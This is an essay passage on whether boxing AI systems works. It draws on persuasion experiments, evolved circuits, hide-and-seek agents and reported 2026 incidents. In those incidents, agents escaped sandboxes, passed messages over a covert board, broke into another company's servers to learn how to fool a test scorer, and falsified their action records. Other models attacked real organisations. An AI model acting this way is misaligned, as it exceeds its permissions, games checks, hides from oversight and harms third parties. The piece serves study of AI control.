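We can learn little about how often persuasion happens in ordinary use from an experiment that assigns people a topic and a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version did so for eight weeks, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

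The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. A different group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Immediately afterwards, their opinions had moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The hidden campaign's effect was small partly because it had few openings. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people assigned to the campaign never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

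A gatekeeper whose job is to discuss release is much like the people who had the open conversation. A chemist who asks a boxed AI about solvents is closer to those who got the hidden campaign, since an argument for letting the AI out would seem very odd in a conversation about solvents. Overseers can therefore reduce the risk by keeping conversations to the work and giving the people who talk to the AI no power to release it. These measures don't protect against harmful advice about the solvents, which the chemist may follow without special persuasion, like the paid helper in *That Alien Message*.

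### From an opinion to a broken rule

Shifting people's views on a policy question by 13 points is much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule. The participants had no orders to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds. A guard bound by a rule can also find an argument unanswerable and still refuse to let the AI out.

There is some evidence that AI changes people's actions as well as their opinions. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity, raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. In *Commercial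 Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 61% of people chose a sponsored book when an AI tried to sell it to them, compared with 22% and 27% in two conditions without such persuasion. But these were low-stakes choices that nobody had forbidden, and neither study tested how many people would break a serious rule.

If guards may open the box once they are satisfied that the AI is safe, as Yudkowsky's opponents proposed, the AI only has to change their judgement, which these systems demonstrably do well. It would have to make them disobey if the rule were never to open the box. Anybody who hopes to use the system more widely some day would naturally choose the first rule.

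Institutions can make up for some of this weakness. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum discussion started by Byzantine Laser, another member pointed out that many real prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way because they face a system of checks rather than one person. If two guards had to agree on the same day, and each independently gave in once in a thousand conversations, the yearly risk would fall from 31% to about 0.04%. But two guards who hear the same arguments from the same AI are not independent. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the connections to people who have little or no contact with the AI.

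### How narrow is text?

Text alone is a powerful channel when the receiver is human, and narrowing it helps less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by holding an AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Its replies shrank from an average of 294 words to 55, and it waited about a minute and a half before sending each one. Its persuasive effect fell by less than a third, from about 14 points to just under 10, which still matched the coached debaters.

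A limit must be far tighter than this to rule out conversation. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation. The four-answer box would need about 12 weeks to spell out that many words at full capacity, and over four years at 5 bits of slack a day.

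## Experiments in which learning systems did more than their outputs suggested

A boxed system that nobody talks to still runs on physical hardware, and hardware has effects its designers never meant anyone to use. In the 1990s, researchers began to find that systems could come to use these effects through trial and error alone.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, let a computer design a circuit by testing designs on a real chip, without the rules that engineers normally follow. The computer could rewire the chip by loading new settings. Thompson used a corner of the chip with 100 cells, each linked to its immediate neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits determined what every cell did and where it sent its signals.

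The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson did not supply one. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and many people thought that 100 such cells could not distinguish the tones.

An evolutionary algorithm, which imitates natural selection, designed the circuit. It started with 50 random bit strings, loaded each one into the chip, played the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The algorithm kept the best string unchanged for the next generation. It made the other 49 by copying or combining strings, favoring high scorers, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

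None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The algorithm tried at most 250,000 of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible settings, so it succeeded by building on small improvements.

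Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. An inspector with a complete wiring diagram would have concluded that these cells did nothing. Thompson suspected that they acted on their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic effects, and later tests suggested that they slightly changed the timing of nearby signals. The circuit did not work in simulation, or when researchers rebuilt it from separate chips.

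The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range of temperatures during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best design into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it needed another 100 generations to perform perfectly again.

### The search for an oscillator that produced a radio

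The radio experiment that impressed Bostrom came a few years later. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Layzell used a board with ten transistors, which a computer could connect in any combination by setting the board's many switches.

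Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had no early successes to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each measurement lasted only two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had included any parts intended for a radio.

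Layzell's circuits used other features of the room. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Earlier circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because it was part of their electrical path.

These results are good evidence that the channels designers intend are not the only ones a system has, which security researchers studying covert channels had already concluded about ordinary computers. They are weaker evidence that a boxed AI would find a way to send messages out, because the evolved radio received an unplanned signal rather than sending one.

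An outward channel is harder to find by trial and error, because the search needs a score for each attempt. Thompson reports that earlier experiments failed when the scoring checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for slight improvements. A boxed system that tried to signal through some stray physical effect would usually get no feedback until a receiver had picked up the message and replied. Without partial credit, it could not run through a quarter of a million attempts. A system that understood physics might need far fewer, but results from a blind search cannot show how many.

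According to Bird and Layzell, a device can develop a new sense only if it exists in the physical world and its parts respond to many kinds of influence and have no fixed function. Ordinary computers largely fail the last condition, because engineers work hard to make each part of a chip do one job. A program can still cause side effects through the way it uses memory, as the phone-frequency transmitter showed, but it cannot rewire the processor it runs on. Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation cannot produce a new sense, because its programmers have to decide in advance what can affect what. This favours testing systems in simulated worlds, although programmers do not always foresee what their rules allow.

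### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The arena contains walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At every step, an agent chooses how to move or turn, whether to grab an object, and whether to lock an object in place. Hiders score a point when no seeker can see any of them and lose one otherwise, and the seekers' scores are the reverse. Agents get no reward for touching a box. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 of the game's 240 steps.

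Grabbing and locking are yes-or-no choices, so together they offer four combinations at each step, the same number as the four-answer box offers. Over a game's 240 steps, these two choices alone allow 4²⁴⁰ sequences, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴. The agents started by acting randomly and improved by playing against each other.

| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
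| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers move ramps up to the forts and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

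The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. At one game a minute, 458 million games would take about 870 years.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. They did not foresee that agents would ride on boxes, which they call box surfing. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are off the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds on to it can move the box along with itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers did not know their environment supported some of the strategies. Although they had designed every action the agents could take, they could not predict from those actions what the agents would do.

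The researchers were surprised again by a variant of the game in which hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They had hoped to see the hiders build a large fort around the food. After long training, the hiders instead used the opening phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. A monitor that approved pushes, grabs and locks one at a time would have had no grounds for blocking any of them.

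Sutton and colleagues gave their simulated agent ready-made routines for leaving a room, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had to learn to combine single steps into routines such as fetching a ramp. The hide-and-seek experiment is therefore fairly direct support for premise 2, at least in a simple world. But the agents needed a lot of help to learn. Training that processed too little experience at a time never reached the fourth stage. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the number of agents and the starting positions, only two stages appeared. During training, they also let the part of the system that estimates future rewards see the whole arena, including what was hidden from the agents. Without this access, training with the same computing budget stopped at the third stage.

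The skills did not carry over well to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tests in the same kind of arena, and the agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of them. In another test, building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had built forts through hundreds of millions of games learned slightly more slowly than agents that started with no training.

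The computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski told Quanta Magazine that the experiment contained no groundbreaking methods, since AI had already invented new strategies in more complicated video games. This is a fair objection to calling the experiment a breakthrough, but the case against simple boxing is stronger if AI systems routinely combine small actions into strategies that nobody planned.

The number of games is a more serious limit for a boxed system. It could not try to get past the same overseers even a hundred times, let alone 458 million, without their noticing. A system that had to learn through repeated attempts would need a good simulation of its overseers to practise on, or skills from elsewhere.

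### One token at a time

Language models bring skills to a task from their training on human writing. Their outputs are also narrower than their work suggests. At each step, a model emits one *token*, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It then reads the whole text so far, including the new token, and emits the next.

A model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it can choose from, typically contains between 50,000 and a few hundred thousand tokens. With 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, which is only about eight times as much as one letter from the four-answer box. A model restricted to four tokens could in principle spell out the same text in a little over eight times as many steps, although it would probably do it badly without training.

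The number of steps matters much more. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released earlier in 2026, can take in up to a million tokens and write up to 128,000, roughly the length of a novel, in a single response. An agent working on a project produces many responses. It writes a command, reads what the computer returns, and decides what to write next.

O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports tests of a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, by the firm Artificial Analysis. The model produced 275 million tokens over nine sets of tests and took an average of 45 minutes per task. The average task cost $26.54, and output costs $40 per million tokens, so the model wrote at most about 660,000 tokens per task on average. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that many tokens could carry up to 11 million bits, which the four-answer box would need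 about 300 years to send. Real text carries far less, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish, and much of what a model writes is notes for its own use.

This comparison suggests that the four-answer box is restrictive mainly because it allows only 50 answers a day. If the system inside could answer as fast as a language model writes, being limited to four letters would be a small obstacle. Laboratory studies have also tested whether language models can hide messages in ordinary text.

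Mathematics offers a clear recent example of many small outputs adding up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it out so that a computer can check every step. One faulty step makes a formal proof fail, but the checker reports each error and the author can correct it before going on. Without these corrections, a proof with thousands of steps would be nearly impossible, by the same arithmetic that makes a five-step plan unlikely to succeed. A model that writes computer programs can similarly find and correct errors by running them.

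When the checker allows many failed attempts, success at long tasks is better evidence about the steps of an escape plan that an AI can take unobserved, such as testing a program inside the box, than about the steps people can see.

### Paid work as a test

Proof checkers accept only proofs, so a broader test is whether people would pay for what an AI makes. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from freelance professionals, in 23 categories including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

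An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare its version with the professional's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The index is the share of projects that meet this standard. Projects get no partial credit, so a working web game with unprofessional graphics counts as a failure.

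In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents sent an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check their own work and fix mistakes.

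Progress since then has been very fast. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that three new models had beaten every earlier one. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists the scores as 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

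Better models were not the only reason for the rise. According to 新智元, the agents in the summer round had a second AI agent as a critic, which opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. These differences make it difficult to tell how much each model had improved. They matter less for judging what a box might let through, because the critic used the same kinds of output as the agent it was correcting. A test of a model working alone can underestimate what the same model does with a critic and a larger budget.

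Researchers often measure an AI agent by *task length*, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. 新智元 reports that this is true in areas such as programming but not on the Remote Labor Index. A success rate of 41.3% therefore does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 can reliably do anything that takes a person eleven and a half hours. It might finish a long data project and fail at a short drawing. This unevenness would also make it hard to predict from a plan's length whether a boxed system could carry it out.

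Work on the index's projects is also quite different from work inside a narrow box. In the summer round, each agent had 24 hours, a powerful processor and tools for operating a computer, so a machine carried out its commands as soon as it wrote them. A model that could only show text to a reader would need the reader to type its commands in. The index leaves out projects that involve talking with a client or working in a team, and any plan that relied on an accomplice would need similar skills.

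Even so, 41.3% is a high score for complete projects that professionals had sold or published, so the toddler at the keyboard is a poor comparison for current systems. They can find long, useful sequences in their output space, often on a project they have never seen. But they still fail on more than half the projects, which would be a poor record for the exposed steps of an escape.

In the summer round, the Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI could replace the human evaluators. 新智元 reports that the automated evaluators gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score it deserved. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of an object, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file and examining the object's shape. An overseer who relies on AI to inspect a long project can miss similar fakes, even when every file is available.

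### Where the goals came from

The fake images are weak evidence about motive, though the other experiments provide even less. A system with no aim beyond its task could produce them, because work that looks finished can satisfy an evaluator.

In the other experiments, people chose the goal and the system reached it in an unexpected way. Nothing in Thompson's or Layzell's experiment was trying to communicate. Thompson's algorithm favoured circuits whose output differed between two tones, whatever physical effect caused the difference. It had no representation of the power supply and no goal of using it. Layzell's search produced a radio because the scoring rewarded strong signals and the room was full of them.

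In hide-and-seek, hiders learned to run away from the arena, shielding themselves with boxes as they went, because seekers could not see them outside it. Baker and colleagues list this among the unwanted behaviours, and the rules of the game deduct ten points from any agent that goes too far outside. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily mistake it for an escape.

This is compatible with Omohundro's argument that a system may cross a boundary to achieve an ordinary goal. It does not show that a system with a different goal would do so, or that a system would continue after its overseers forbade it. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 are better evidence on that question, because they were working on tasks for people who had not intended them to leave.

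## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026

### A result posted in the wrong place

The least harmful of these cases involved an agent that left its sandbox to hand in its work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In an internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a method that significantly improved the result.

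OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing website, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published its results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The contest probably benefited, but OpenAI could not take the information back, and the same would be true of a result it had good reason to keep secret.

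The model crossed the boundary because two sets of instructions conflicted and it followed the wrong one; it didn't need an unusual goal. From this and similar cases, OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. Overseers of the four-answer box have the same problem if they approve one letter at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews a whole run and can interrupt it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

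OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators found that agents from other tests had broken into another company's servers.

### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in separate sandboxes and had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. But they sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared service that stored software packages and could fetch new ones from the internet. The agents discovered that they could leave text in this service for one another to read, and they used it as a message board.

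This was a covert channel in Lampson's sense, since OpenAI had intended the service only to deliver software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that posting on the main board required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages. Someone reviewing the agents' permissions one by one would therefore have had no obvious reason to remove any of them.

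Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds the 27 June alert, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds OpenAI's 17 July enquiry.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known note, asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
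| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the package service fail, and the security team steps in |
| 8 July | After OpenAI rebuilds the service, which erases the board, agents in new tests set up another |
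| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, until the company shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
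| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and says so publicly |

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem three times before the alert of 19 July, which came 68 days after the first note. The leaders who handled the failure of the package service in July did not know what the internal team had seen in May, or did not understand its significance. They removed the flaw they knew about and let the tests resume. The staff thus judged a series of events one at a time, much as a simple monitor judges outputs. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

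### How the agents worked together

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

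The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents often understood messages that seemed to contain far too little context, apparently without needing a code agreed in advance. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

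Each entry on the board could hold only a short text, so the agents cut files into pieces. During the week, they shared at least 5,161 files as about 973,000 entries, or roughly 190 entries per file. Many of these files contained programs, but no single entry would have run on a computer, just as one letter from the four-answer box would not.

The agents also divided up the work. One agent running out of budget passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then set up several projects and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. A monitor that followed one agent from start to finish would have captured only a fragment of such a project. This is a problem for the remedy OpenAI had described on 20 July, because the relevant sequence of actions spanned hundreds of separate runs.

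The agents often collaborated clumsily. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to obtain a hidden string called a flag. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the incident.

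According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most early news reports assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They had read about the test online and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating.

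OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks. Instead, they broke into another company over several days, which did not improve their scores.

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which an AI whose goal is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers* tries to take over the software that records it. Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals also fits. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason in their written reasoning, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. These figures are rough because an AI sorted the reasons and an agent could have more than one.

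Habits learned in training are a simpler explanation for part of the behaviour. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards during training after probing their environment in forbidden ways, and that such probing then became more common. An agent may therefore have looked for credentials partly because similar searches had been rewarded before, without working out why credentials are useful. OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams, and it thinks the unauthorised messages began as an extension of that habit. The two explanations suggest different repairs, but either one is enough to satisfy premise 5.

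Some agents also reduced their own chances of success to help the others. To learn about the scorer, they ended their runs early or risked breaking software they needed. When one agent hesitated, it received a message urging it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. This behaviour is hard to explain as each agent maximising its own score, although many of the agents that volunteered believed they had already failed.

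### The agents that refused

A few agents refused to take part. One read the board, described what it found as "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, and left. Others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. When one agent suggested sending the owner of a private dataset a polite request for access, another vetoed the message as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

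These refusals had little effect on the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One paused over whether it had permission, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. These results give overseers little reason to expect that one AI will report another.

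The investigators had to rely on AI to read about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying but could not rule that out, and they caught several mistakes. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from the board's own contents, but the findings about motives are less reliable.

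### What the attack cost

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios. They downloaded four private code repositories, credentials, and some internal data. On the way, they broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company.

OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. The company paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build better defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

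### A box that was open by mistake

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

These models did not have to break out of anything, because a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Each model had instructions to find a hidden flag by attacking a fictional target, and nobody had specified where it could look.

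In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it recognised that the system was real but continued. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to continue its attack. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, realised that the target was real, and ended the attack.

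Anthropic first judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' aims, and found no deliberate attempt to escape. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) took a more serious view, attributing the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. By then the company had found a fourth incident, from January, and had widened its search to about 481 million records without finding anything else as serious.

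Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model had originally decided to stop, but that decision looked less impressive after it continued the attack in most of its reruns. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

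The company also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught them. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Gatekeepers in the role-played games lost in a similar way, but in this case nobody was trying to persuade the monitor.

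In both of Anthropic's accounts, unlike in OpenAI's case, every run involved a single copy of Claude that worked on its assigned task without contacting other agents or hiding its actions. The incidents are good evidence that a capable system can do damage through a connection its overseers have forgotten. Claude never encountered a working barrier, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether it would have broken through one.

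### Compared with the early scenarios

| | Early scenarios | Hugging Face incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplice | People, laboratories or captured computers outside the box | Other agents, each in its own sandbox | None |
| Motive | Freedom, or means to a further goal | Passing a test | Passing a test |
| Ability | Far beyond human | Expert hacking by hundreds of agents at once | Mostly basic hacking techniques |
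| Secrecy | Careful deception of the overseers | Mostly aimed at an automatic scorer | No concealment found |
| Detection | Too late, if at all | 68 days after the first note | Up to seven months later, in old records |
| Quality of the box | Usually strict | A sandbox with a shared, connected service | Open to the internet by mistake |

The Hugging Face incident is the closest real match to the accomplice scenario. OpenAI's agents found accomplices in neighbouring sandboxes, whereas Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had expected an AI's helpers to be people or machines outside its box. Separate sandboxes did not isolate the agents from each other, because all the sandboxes connected to the same package service.

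The agents' advantage came largely from their numbers, and none of them needed to think a million times faster than their overseers. Hundreds of agents could try different approaches at once, and every agent on the board could use whatever one of them found.

The agents' motive is the largest difference from the early stories. Vinge's prisoner wants to leave the house, whereas the systems in all the 2026 cases crossed a boundary because something on the other side seemed useful for a task people had given them. This supports the less dramatic version of the argument, in which a box can fail even if the AI does not want freedom.

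The agents hid less from their overseers than the AIs in the stories do. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and they wrote their messages in abbreviated English, in a service that OpenAI ran itself. They did work hard to deceive the scorer. They developed a way to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained such falsifications, though all the ones they found were small and obvious tests.

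That makes the slow detection more troubling. In *That Alien Message*, the keepers never look at what their simulated people say to one another, which seemed unrealistic. At OpenAI, people did look, but the tests continued. An exposed step that triggers an alert protects the overseers only if the alert reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the run.

The boxes, however, were much weaker than those in the stories. An agent in OpenAI's sandboxes could write and run programs, and could reach an internet-connected service. Neither company's incidents therefore test a box that can only show a few letters on a screen. The incidents support the premises about receivers, foresight and motive, but the premise that very narrow outputs can add up to something harmful still rests on the arithmetic and the experiments with simpler systems.

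### Loss of control or bad security

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Cotra goes further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of an AI cheating on a test involved a single agent that edited the test or looked up the answers. In this incident, over a thousand agents cooperated for days on projects that outlasted some of the agents working on them. Cotra wrote that, compared with those earlier cases, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

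This estimate is based on the argument that another jump of the same size might lead agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. Cotra expected AI agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might come to control the company, and governments and armies might by then depend on its systems.

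Nobody can check the 50% figure, because there is no way to measure the distance to a takeover. The forecast about hidden operations is more useful, since events can prove it wrong. It also depends on agents changing what they try to do. Cotra admits that these agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy, but thinks they could easily have been stealthy if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. That is plausible given how much effort they spent on the scorer, though it is still a guess about agents with a different aim.

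Others blame mostly poor security. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by giving the models about 200 impossible tasks. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not simply unplugged the internet. Another thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system that tries very hard to complete its task and finds that communicating and hiding information help it do so.

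OpenAI's findings give this view considerable support. The company had switched off many of its product safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Its monitors for written reasoning were not running during these tests either. In a test it built after the incident, using the instructions and supporting software from the production version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

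There were so many agents that even a hundredfold reduction in the attack rate could leave a few attackers. If 2% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure without the production safeguards, that would be 400 agents. Reducing the rate by a factor of 100 leaves four, and one is enough to find a way out and post it on a shared board. The others would be much less likely to follow, so an attack by 700 agents would become improbable, but an escape by one agent would not.

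The agents also found several flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI could not have repaired a flaw that nobody had discovered, so better security would have meant connecting the sandboxes to fewer services. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

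Critics disagree about whether OpenAI overdramatized the incident or underplayed it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the first disclosure was mainly a publicity announcement and only secondly an admission of fault. Publicity may have shaped the wording, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and later published its own technical evidence. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes the company for treating the problem as mostly "prosaic".

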